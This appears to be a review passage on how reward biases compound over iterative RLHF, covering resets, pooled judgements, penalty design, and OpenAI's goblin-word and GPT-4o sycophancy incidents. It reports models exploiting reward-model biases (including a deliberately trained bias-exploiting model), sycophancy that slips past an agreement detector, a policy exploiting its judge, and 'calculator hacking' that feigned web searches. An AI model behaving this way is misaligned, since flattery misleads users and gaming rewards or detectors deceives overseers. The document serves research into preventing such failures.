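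Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in the run without a penalty, which used the same reward model and number of steps, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers repeated each setting with four random seeds. One likely explanation for the shift is that hedging takes up words and, as Fein and colleagues found, this reward model already penalised it. The penalties were also heavy, since a difference of 4 points corresponds to winning 98% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. A milder penalty might do less damage.

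Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another trait, because a policy trained on the corrected reward writes different answers. They recommend optimising at least two policies against that reward and measuring several traits in their outputs. None of the 30 published remedies they examined came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

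A second kind of spread occurs when a model learns to exploit some biases and then exploits others that training never rewarded. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* by deliberately training a model to exploit biases. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing about fifty reward model biases, such as giving higher scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They then used DPO to reward answers that exploited these biases, but left five of the biases out.

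DPO made the model exploit the five untrained biases more often as well. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-reward answers made the model exploit them less often than before. The researchers suspect that their filter left in some examples where an untrained bias could have applied but did not, and that imitating these examples would teach a model to avoid that bias.

Before DPO, the model had been trained on descriptions of all the biases, including the five that DPO left out. The experiment therefore shows that a model can extend a rewarded strategy to other biases described in its training data, but not that it would discover such biases without the descriptions. The training was also far more direct than ordinary RLHF, because the researchers generated many of the answers by instructing the model to maximise the reward model's score. ChatGPT's use of creature words is better evidence that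 a bias can spread by accident.

### What a matched control would look like

Shapira and colleagues point out that when a trait increases during training, it is often unclear whether the reward, the algorithm or both are responsible. Long training can also do damage by itself. When Chen and colleagues trained one model for two rounds on the same fixed preference data, its length-controlled win rate fell from 12.7% to 5.0%, even though the model had supplied none of the labels. Most studies of response length do not include a control run of the same duration that differs only in having an unbiased reward.

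Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a template for such a comparison in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, although they studied general degradation rather than a reward bias. They trained two series of models for five generations from the same starting point. Each model in one series learned only from text written by its predecessor, while each model in the other learned from fresh real text, with the same number of tokens and training steps. The researchers treated the difference between the two series in each generation as the damage from generated data.

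By the fifth generation, the smaller of the two models had 2.13 times the perplexity of its control on real text, and the larger had 1.46 times. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Continued training on real text changed perplexity much less, so most of the increase came from the generated data.

The same design would work for a reward bias. Researchers could train two policies from one checkpoint with the same prompts, number of steps and schedule of reference resets, using a reward model with the spurious preference for one policy and a reward model without it for the other. Edited reward models like those that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used to forecast headers and length would make this feasible. If the trait rose from 10% to 34% with the biased reward model but only to 22% with the other, the bias would account for 12 of the 24 percentage points.

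A third series would train against the biased reward but restart from the original checkpoint every round. This would show how much of those 12 points depends on carrying the policy over from one round to the next. Each series would need several random seeds, since sycophancy failed to grow again in half of the reruns by Roe and colleagues.

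## Experiments on training schedules and other ways to dampen growth

Even if the judges' preferences stay the same, developers can control how much carries over from one training round to the next. They can keep or discard old judgements, combine several reward models, or reset the policy to its starting point. Wolf and colleagues compared these choices in the first systematic study of overoptimisation in repeated RLHF.

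### Four rounds with a fixed judge

The policy was a 410-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on example answers. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The researchers fitted a much smaller reward model (70 million parameters in some runs, 160 million in others) to these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The KL penalty was very light, with a nominal $\tau$ of 10,000. Nearly every schedule ran with eight random seeds, and one ran with four.

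In the first round, gold reward rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. That is an extreme distance, since raising a trait from 10% of answers to all of them takes only 2.3 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at that distance, provided each round had restarted from the initial policy.

The difference between learned and gold reward shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained under every schedule. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two rewards, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy was far from its starting point.

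### Which judgements and reward models to keep

The researchers tried fitting each reward model to the latest judgements only, to all judgements so far, or to a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Pooling all judgements gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. The fixed-size sample was only slightly better than the latest judgements alone. The benefit of pooling therefore seems to come mostly from having more judgements (4,000 by the last round instead of 1,000) and less from including answers by older policies.

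Researchers also tried combining the reward models from all rounds. An ensemble averages their scores, which reduces the effect of an error that only one model makes. A more cautious version uses the lowest score, so an answer scores well only if every model rates it highly. A third method averages the models' parameters into a single model, which takes less compute to run.

With the smaller reward models, none of these clearly beat using the latest one. With the larger ones, the ensemble and the lowest-score rule came close to the results of pooling by the fourth round. But combining reward models can't remove a preference they all share. In this experiment they had the same judge and base model, both of which can introduce bias.

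### Where the next policy starts

Restarting from the initial policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies improved every round with the same handling of judgements. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policies' failure to a loss of randomness during prolonged training. A policy that always gives similar answers rarely samples a better one to learn from.

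The third option blends the parameters of the policies that started and ended the previous round:

$$\text{new start} = (1-a)\,\text{old start} + a\,\text{old end}$$

Setting $a = 1$ continues from the last policy, and $a = 0$ restarts from the initial one. Blending steadily improved the average gold reward and worked better with the larger reward model, but it could not recover runs that had badly overoptimised and did not match restarting within four rounds. But restarting discards the previous round's policy training, which limits how far the policy can improve.

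The most successful schedule, with pooled judgements and a restarted policy, is close to the weekly scheme that Bai and colleagues used in 2022.

### Biases that the judge shares

The main limitation of the experiment is that it treats a fixed gold model's scores as the truth. If the gold model gives long answers an extra 0.2 for no good reason, a learned reward model that does the same is counted as correct, and a policy that writes longer answers appears to have improved. A schedule could even score best by passing on the gold model's bias most accurately. The results therefore cover only mistakes in the learned reward model, and what happens to a bias in the gold model has to be worked out from theory.

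Suppose a trait starts at 10% and the judge's bias gives $\tau\Delta = 1$ in every round. Under the one-round formula, a policy that restarts from 10% each round always ends at 23%. A policy that continues, with the reference reset to the latest policy, reaches 23%, 45%, 69% and 86% over four rounds. Pooling judgements changes neither result, because the older judgements contain the same bias. Restarting also leaves the bias in place, but it stops the growth from accumulating across rounds.

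### Reweighting old judgements

Fresh judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to gain some of their benefit from the original comparisons. A reward model that is too simple to match the judges everywhere will match them best on answers like those in its training data. As the policy changes, its answers move away from that data. The researchers therefore refit the reward model, giving each old pair a weight that depends on how likely the current policy $\pi_t$ is to write it, compared with the initial policy $\pi_0$:

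$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is twice as likely to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times as much. With unlimited comparisons, this weighting would produce the best available reward model for the current policy's answers.

When comparisons are limited, a few pairs can dominate the fit, so the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 for language models. This exponent alone gives a pair that has become a million times more likely only about 1.4% more weight than one whose probability has not changed, which made the correction mild.

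In Reddit summarisation, a gold reward model scored a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries above reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, and 73.6% after three rounds with reweighting. Gains on chatbot instructions were smaller, for example from 66.1% to 69.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the judgements and the evaluation for the summarisation task, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

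Much of the improvement came from resetting the reference policy after every round, which the method does in addition to reweighting. In a test with one random seed, resetting the reference without refitting the reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so the reset accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

Ackermann and colleagues got better results when they refitted less often, using fewer, longer rounds, whereas the calculation by Gao and colleagues suggests that dividing the same distance into more rounds is better. PPO relies on a running estimate of expected reward, and Ackermann and colleagues suspect that this estimate was still inaccurate early in each round, after the reward had changed.

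Reweighting adds no new judgements, so it cannot correct the judges' biases. In practice, it also reveals little about kinds of answer that the initial policy never produced.

### Fixed and moving reference policies

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested reference resets directly, without refitting the reward model. The table shows win rates against reference answers. A gold reward model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 nano judged the chatbot answers. The last column shows an alternative, gradient regularisation, which was not included in the summarising comparison.

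| Task and policy | Fixed reference | Reset reference | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | |
| Chatbot, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

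Resets helped a great deal with three of the four summarising policies but made little difference, or did harm, on the chatbot task.

When researchers varied the KL penalty for Pythia 1B on summaries, no fixed setting matched the resets. The one-round formula implies that resets only let optimisation pressure add up over rounds, in which case developers could get the same result by weakening the penalty.

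They attribute the difference to what happens late in each round. After the reward stops rising, further training moves the policy towards a "flat" region, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. In their runs, the learned reward matched the gold model more closely there, so the next round began with a more accurate reward.

Gradient regularisation aims directly for flat regions by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient, and it needs no reference policy. The researchers also tested it on school mathematics problems, with a small language model judging whether answers were correct. Without any penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

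Gradient regularisation and resets are both better suited to curbing strange, high-scoring answers than a mild, widespread bias. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could favour a region that is flat but wrong. A small length bonus on nearly every answer may well produce such a region. Resets would then let the bias accumulate, as they may have done in the experiment with planted preferences for lists and bold text.

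The policies in these reset experiments continued from one round to the next and still improved, unlike the continuing policies of Wolf and colleagues. One likely reason is the strength of the KL penalty. The reweighting experiments used $\tau = 20$ instead of 10,000, so each round probably did less damage to the policy that the next round started from.

### When refitting reinforces an error

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers may not fix errors in the reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that ordinary training ignores the policy's influence on the next reward model. A policy can then exploit an error in the reward and also supply training data that reinforces the error.

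Their remedy adjusts the reward to take account of the next refit. For a reward model trained by squared error, a simplified version of the adjusted reward is

$$r(y) - c\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla r(y)\rVert^2$$

Here $U(y)$ is the true quality of the answer and $c$ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor is large when training on an answer would change its score a lot. The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. True quality is normally unknown, so the researchers estimate the error from the change in an answer's score between two successive reward models. If the latest refit lowered the score, the answer was probably overrated, and the policy should avoid it more strongly than its current score alone would warrant.

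They first tested this in a simulation where true quality was known. Ordinary training first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. The reward model was a small network that kept only 50 answers at a time, five of them new each round. Drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent true quality, and a larger network substantially improved ordinary training. This fits the earlier inference that new answers alone should not distort a reward model flexible enough to fit its judge.

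Over 500 rounds, ordinary training of a 1-billion-parameter language model chose the answer with the highest current reward from each set of eight. A separate model then compared the resulting policies on 817 questions. The policy trained with the estimated correction won 54.6% of the comparisons that had a winner, but 374 were ties. A version that computed the correction from the training judge's own preferences won 63.2%. Some of its advantage may come from those preferences, which ordinary training did not have when choosing answers. The comparisons also don't show that ordinary training made the policy worse than it was at the start.

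Gauthier and colleagues trained only the last layer of their reward model, which limited how well it could fit the judge. Wolf and colleagues found the opposite trend, as their reward models improved over the rounds. The results suggest that developers should use a reward model with enough capacity and refit it on more than the most recent answers.

### Restarting the model while its data loop continues

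A restarted model can still learn tendencies from its predecessor's text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested this without a reward model in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026). They trained a language model with 500 million parameters on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions, then on five successive sets of generated biographies. One schedule continued training the latest model each time. The other restarted from an earlier checkpoint but still trained it on text from the latest model.

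To measure gender bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between two professions for the person in a real biography. For each profession, they compared the model's accuracy on biographies of men and of women. The typical difference (the root mean square over professions) was 13.2 percentage points after training on human text. Overall accuracy started at 80.1%. The table shows both measures at the end of each schedule. One set of generated biographies began with the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and the other used three complete biographies as examples.

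| Training text | Schedule | Final gender gap (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Continue | 12.6 | 74.3% |
| Generated from real openings | Continue | 19.4 | 77.4% |
| Generated from real openings | Restart | 17.9 | 78.0% |
| Generated from examples | Continue | 13.5 | 71.7% |
| Generated from examples | Restart | 18.9 | 81.8% |

The gap barely changed in the control model, which kept training on human text, so repeated training alone does not explain the growth. Restarting led to a slightly smaller gap with text generated from real openings, but a larger one with text generated from examples.

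The second result probably doesn't show that restarting makes bias worse. The continuing model's gap reached 18.8 points in the second round and then shrank. By the end, the model scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test, about the same as random guessing, so it may have become less biased only because it became less capable. The smaller difference in the other comparison could be due to chance, since the gap often moved by several points between rounds.

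Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting only partly reduces the growth and that exposure to the generated text is the main cause. Nobody selected the text, but the researchers sampled it at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely. The sampling itself may therefore have selected for common associations, such as nurses being women.

### Why old judgements help and old text can hurt

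Wolf and colleagues found in an experiment that pooling old judgements improved the reward model, whereas Hardt calculated that keeping old generated text slows a model's recovery from a bad habit. The two results are compatible because models learn different things from judgements than from text.

Suppose an early policy used headers in 30% of its answers, and judges are indifferent to headers. When judges compare two otherwise equally good answers, one with headers and one without, the one with headers wins about half the time. A reward model fitted to these comparisons learns to give headers no extra reward, however often the policy used them. If the developers instead train the next model to imitate the policy's answers, it learns to use headers 30% of the time.

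A judgement by a fixed judge provides new information about that judge's standard, even if an old policy wrote the answers. More judgements make the estimate of the standard more precise and cover more kinds of answer. Generated text mainly contains information about the model that wrote it, so training on it without an independent check adds little new information. In the notation of the retraining theory, $\varphi$ is zero for the judgements and close to 1 for the generated text.

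Old judgements lose this advantage if the standard has changed, for example because developers rewrote the instructions or replaced the judge. They also lose it if the labels came from the system being trained, as when a policy ranks its own answers by its implicit reward. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a related case, in which a reward model learns from comparisons between the answers of successive policies. When trained only on these comparisons, the reward model became slightly worse, although the policy was less affected.

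### The smallest penalty that stops a trait from growing

Neither pooling nor restarting removes a judge's own preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. They look for the policy that is closest to the ideal trained policy $\pi_\tau$ but agrees with users' false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does.

Let $p$ be the frequency of agreeing answers under the reference policy and $p'$ their frequency under $\pi_\tau$. Suppose training would increase agreement, so that $p' > p$. For a candidate policy with frequency $q$, the KL divergence from $\pi_\tau$ splits into

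$$q\log\frac{q}{p'} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p'} + q\,K_1 + (1-q)\,K_0$$

$K_1$ is the divergence between the two policies when only agreeing answers count, and $K_0$ is the divergence when only correcting answers count. Both are zero if the candidate keeps the relative probabilities that $\pi_\tau$ gives to answers of the same kind. The first two terms shrink as $q$ approaches $p'$, so the best permitted choice is $q = p$. The solution therefore lowers the probability of every agreeing answer by one factor and raises the probability of every correcting answer by another.

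Subtracting a constant $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer has exactly this effect. Without the penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the averages of $e^{\tau r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty multiplies the odds by a further $e^{-\tau\lambda}$. For agreement to stay at its starting frequency, the two factors must cancel, which gives

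$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If agreement adds the same $\Delta$ to every answer's reward, $\lambda$ equals $\Delta$. Otherwise, $\lambda$ can depend on the optimisation pressure. In the earlier example, in which a few answers without the trait score very high, $\lambda$ would be 0.79 at $\tau = 0.5$ and zero at $\tau = 2$, where training already makes the trait rarer.

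Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one value of $\lambda$ for all prompts that contain a false belief, which limits agreement on average. They did not test either version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

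Applying the penalty requires recognising both the user's false belief and the model's agreement with it. A length penalty requires only a word count, but agreement can be implicit, as when an answer leaves out facts that contradict the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a detector that reads the policy's internal activity. Any of these will make mistakes, and training may teach the policy to exploit those mistakes.

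Suppose 9% of the reference policy's answers agree openly and 1% agree so subtly that the detector misses them. With $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\tau = 20$, ideal training without a penalty would raise total agreement from 10% to 86%. A penalty of 0.2 on detected answers would limit the total to about 41%, but subtle agreement would rise from 1% to 36%. Even an unlimited penalty on open agreement would leave subtle agreement at about 38%. Developers who measured success with the same detector would see agreement fall from 9% to 6% or less.

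Small errors in $\lambda$ can also accumulate over rounds. If the penalty is too low by 0.01 at $\tau = 20$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.22 each round. If each round started from the previous round's policy and used that policy's frequency of agreement as its limit, agreement would rise from 10% to 86% after twenty rounds. Developers can prevent this by recalculating $\lambda$ every round to bring agreement back to the original model's frequency. With the same error, agreement would then stay at about 12%.

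## Two cases in deployed systems: ChatGPT's goblins and GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI has published accounts of two unintended habits that reached ChatGPT's users, and it traced both at least partly to the reward. One was the spread of creature words, such as "goblin", from GPT-5.1 onwards. The other was flattery of users, caused by an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Both habits arose in full-scale training with many reward signals, whereas most experiments use small models and a single reward. But OpenAI reports no control run for either habit, so the causes are harder to establish.

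### How OpenAI traced the creature words

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI writes that this did not look especially alarming at the time, and the habit may have started earlier.

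A few months later, GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one named "Nerdy" came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

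The instructions explained part of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning to the same task, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

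Developers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it did not obviously explain why other users saw goblins too. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the instructions to responses without them.

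A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data then found many examples containing the two words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, although most of the frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes the resulting loop in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The policy uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
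4. Developers use such answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more inclined to use the word.

### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 dropped. This drop is weak evidence about training, because the same model was now running without the Nerdy instructions. Based on the figures above, retiring the personality should have removed roughly two thirds of the mentions by itself.

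For future models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data containing them. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off.

OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction against it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and any other animals or creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the request. Such an instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

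### The evidence for each step of the loop

The audit of the Nerdy reward rightly compared answers to the same task. It found that answers with creature words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets, but OpenAI does not give the size of the reward gap. The gap need not have been large. Under the one-round formula, a rare word becomes 2.75 times as common, a rise of 175%, when $\tau\Delta$ is about 1. At $\tau = 20$, this requires a gap of only 0.05, which is equivalent to judges preferring the answer with the goblin about 51 times in 100. OpenAI has not published $\tau$, its optimisation pressure, so the real gap could have been quite different.

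It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the playful answers in which they tend to appear. Scoring the same answers again with the creatures edited out would separate the two. Either would be enough to spread the habit, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Let $\omega$ be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The frequency of a trait $g$ then changes by

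$$p_{t+1} - p_t = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(g,\, \omega)$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The covariance rule for ideal training is the special case where $\omega = e^{\tau r}/Z_\tau$, but the equation holds for any training step, ideal or not. A trait can therefore spread just because it accompanies a rewarded one, as length did alongside headers in the runs with edited reward models.

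Soubki and colleagues tested this with sycophancy. They trained a 500-million-parameter language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. Control runs had no suggestions, and every condition had three random seeds. When most suggestions are right, agreeing with them correlates with reward, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

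They measured sycophancy by how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer than when it suggested a different wrong one. The covariance closely accounted for the changes in this measure over 100 training updates. For OpenAI, the equivalent of the runs without suggestions would be a model trained without the Nerdy reward, but its account doesn't include one.

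The transfer to other users was measured directly, but the figures are relative. For example, if the words appeared 780 times per 100,000 responses with the Nerdy instructions and 10 times without them, and both rates then doubled, the increase would be 780 mentions in one condition and 10 in the other. Equal relative growth would be expected if training raised the log-odds of a rare word by the same amount whatever the instructions, so it fits OpenAI's explanation well. However, another reward could also have favoured the words slightly.

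The evidence is weakest for the last two steps. OpenAI found the words in the fine-tuning data but did not isolate how much they contributed. GPT-5.5 could have acquired the habit from that data, from further training against the Nerdy reward, or from both. OpenAI does not say whether or when it removed the reward from GPT-5.5's training. A comparison run with the same rewards but without creature words in the fine-tuning data would have helped settle this. If the words had become just as common in that run, the reused answers would have contributed little.

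There is still a good reason to take the reused answers seriously. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes how to forecast a behaviour's spread from its frequency after supervised fine-tuning and its advantage under the reward. In each batch of training, a behaviour found in a fraction $p$ of answers gains

$$k\,p\,\bar A$$

in log-weight. Here $\bar A$ is the average advantage of those answers, meaning how far their rewards lie above the average for the same prompt, in standard deviations, and $k$ is a constant of the training recipe.

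If answers with the behaviour score $g$ standard deviations above those without it, $\bar A$ is $g(1-p)$ for answers with it and $-gp$ for answers without it. Applying the rule to both groups shows that the log-odds of the behaviour grow by $2k\,g\,p(1-p)$ per batch. A behaviour found in 10% of answers therefore gains log-odds about nine times as fast as one found in 1%. In ideal training, the log-odds of both would grow equally fast, but real training learns only from answers that the policy writes.

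Fine-tuning on earlier answers could thus both preserve a rare word and speed up its next increase, because the word would be more common when reinforcement learning starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares predicted with realised gains across 318 training runs, but these concern principles the developers trained deliberately, and an accidental tic may behave differently.

The 175% rise is also harder to interpret because it comes from ordinary ChatGPT use, so it depends on what users ask and which personality they choose as well as on the model. If the Nerdy share of responses had doubled from 2.5% to 5%, total mentions would have risen by about two thirds without any change to the model. A later OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's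 time in use than between that model and the next. Tracking the words during training therefore gives better evidence than the rise across ChatGPT.

OpenAI also does not explain why a reward for nerdiness should favour goblins. Its instructions for the personality mention playful language and the world's strangeness, which makes fantasy creatures a natural choice but would not explain why the model also mentioned pigeons.

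### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o's flattery appeared much more suddenly. In the year after the model's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For such updates, the company often tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them. The reinforcement learning stage also combines several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

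The April update changed how OpenAI used user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings, like the preferences in other datasets, can favour agreeable answers, and this probably added to the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

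A small calculation shows how separate tests can miss such a problem. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes in 10% of its answers before reinforcement learning, and the usual mix of rewards scores agreement 0.1 lower than correction. At $\tau = 20$, ideal training reduces agreement to 1.5%. Two proposed changes each add 0.07 to the reward for agreement, one by favouring it directly and the other by diluting the signal against it. With either change alone, agreement still scores 0.03 lower than correction and ends at 5.7%, below the initial 10%. With both changes, agreement scores 0.04 higher than correction and rises to 20%.

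OpenAI's tests before the launch gave little warning. The standard evaluations looked good, but no evaluation measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI went with the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison considered this the biggest mistake, because the company had trusted its tests over the people whose job was to notice such problems.

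The user test was also not fully independent of training, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the model was now trained to earn. A model trained this way will tend to do well on the test whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had acknowledged the model was "too sycophantic and annoying", and that outside experts saw no easy fix. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) summarises a similar point from the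 former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin, that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and prompting alone cannot easily undo it. GPT-5.5's goblins later showed the same difficulty.

### Did the flattery compound?

The published account fits a single round of training with a changed mix of rewards better than it fits compounding over repeated rounds. The flattery became conspicuous in one update, and OpenAI names a change in that update that would be expected to cause it. The explanation does not require the flattery to grow from one round to the next. The successful rollback does not distinguish between the two explanations, because restoring the old weights would have removed the new flattery in either case.

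Still, the conditions for a feedback loop were present. Users rated answers that earlier versions of ChatGPT had written, and those ratings influenced the next version. OpenAI also fine-tunes its models on answers written by humans or existing models, so an agreeable tone could pass from one model to another. The launch decision may also have been a slower form of selection. If a company repeatedly releases the candidate models that users rate most highly, traits that win approval have an advantage even when no reward in training favours them.

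It is unclear how long OpenAI had been using ratings in training. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time, since it had been collecting the data for a couple of years. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter, earlier account, describes such ratings as part of how the company teaches its models in general. The detailed account refers only to an "additional" reward signal. If earlier updates also used the ratings, the loop had already run more than once.

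Some reporting suggests that excessive validation began before the April update. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which reported that OpenAI had optimised the chatbot to increase interaction. By March 2025, Altman was receiving emails about conversations in which users felt understood as never before. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

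These cases cannot all have come from an update that was in use for only a few days. They suggest that the April version strengthened an existing tendency, but they don't show that the tendency had been growing from one update to the next. Sycophancy rates for all five updates, measured with the same prompts, would show whether it had. OpenAI has not published such rates, and its launch process did not include a sycophancy test at the time.

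After the rollback, OpenAI began adding such a test and said that it would treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch. In the shorter account, OpenAI also blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This may help if users come to regret being flattered, but it could equally preserve the bias if they keep returning to a model because it agrees with them.

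### Later incidents and slow detection

Williams and colleagues describe another habit that appeared with GPT-5.1 and call it "calculator hacking". The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. They classify this as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how training scores it. Absolute rates are available for this habit, though not for the creature words. There were 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4.

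Their paper proposes a way to find such habits before release. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and search the replies for misbehaviour. A retrospective test showed that this would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 launched. However, the method underestimated how common it would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the actual rate, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce ChatGPT's working conditions closely enough. The method also missed a rise in answers flagged for emotional reliance, from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, against a forecast of 10.6.

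Both models answer the same conversations, so this method avoids the changes in users that complicate the 175% figure. Developers could use it to compare how often two models use each word, and a word that had nearly tripled in frequency would probably stand out before launch. However, someone still has to decide what counts as a problem. Creature words were becoming more common in the same models, but none of the paper's 20 categories covers verbal tics.

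A personal blog post by Bogdanovici, *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, argues that OpenAI caught the goblins because the word is funny and easy to search for. The same training could have changed sentence structure, humour or willingness to contradict a user without leaving any single word to count. This is speculation, but it fits the history of both cases. A text search can detect the goblin habit, yet OpenAI found its cause only after several months and a second, larger increase. OpenAI's standard tests missed the flattery.

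*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the case to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal with catastrophic results. In both, a narrow goal has effects far outside its intended setting. The essay acknowledges that the catastrophic version also requires autonomous goals and a drive to acquire resources. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-5.5 had goblins as a goal, so the case is better evidence about how habits spread than about what goals an advanced AI might have.

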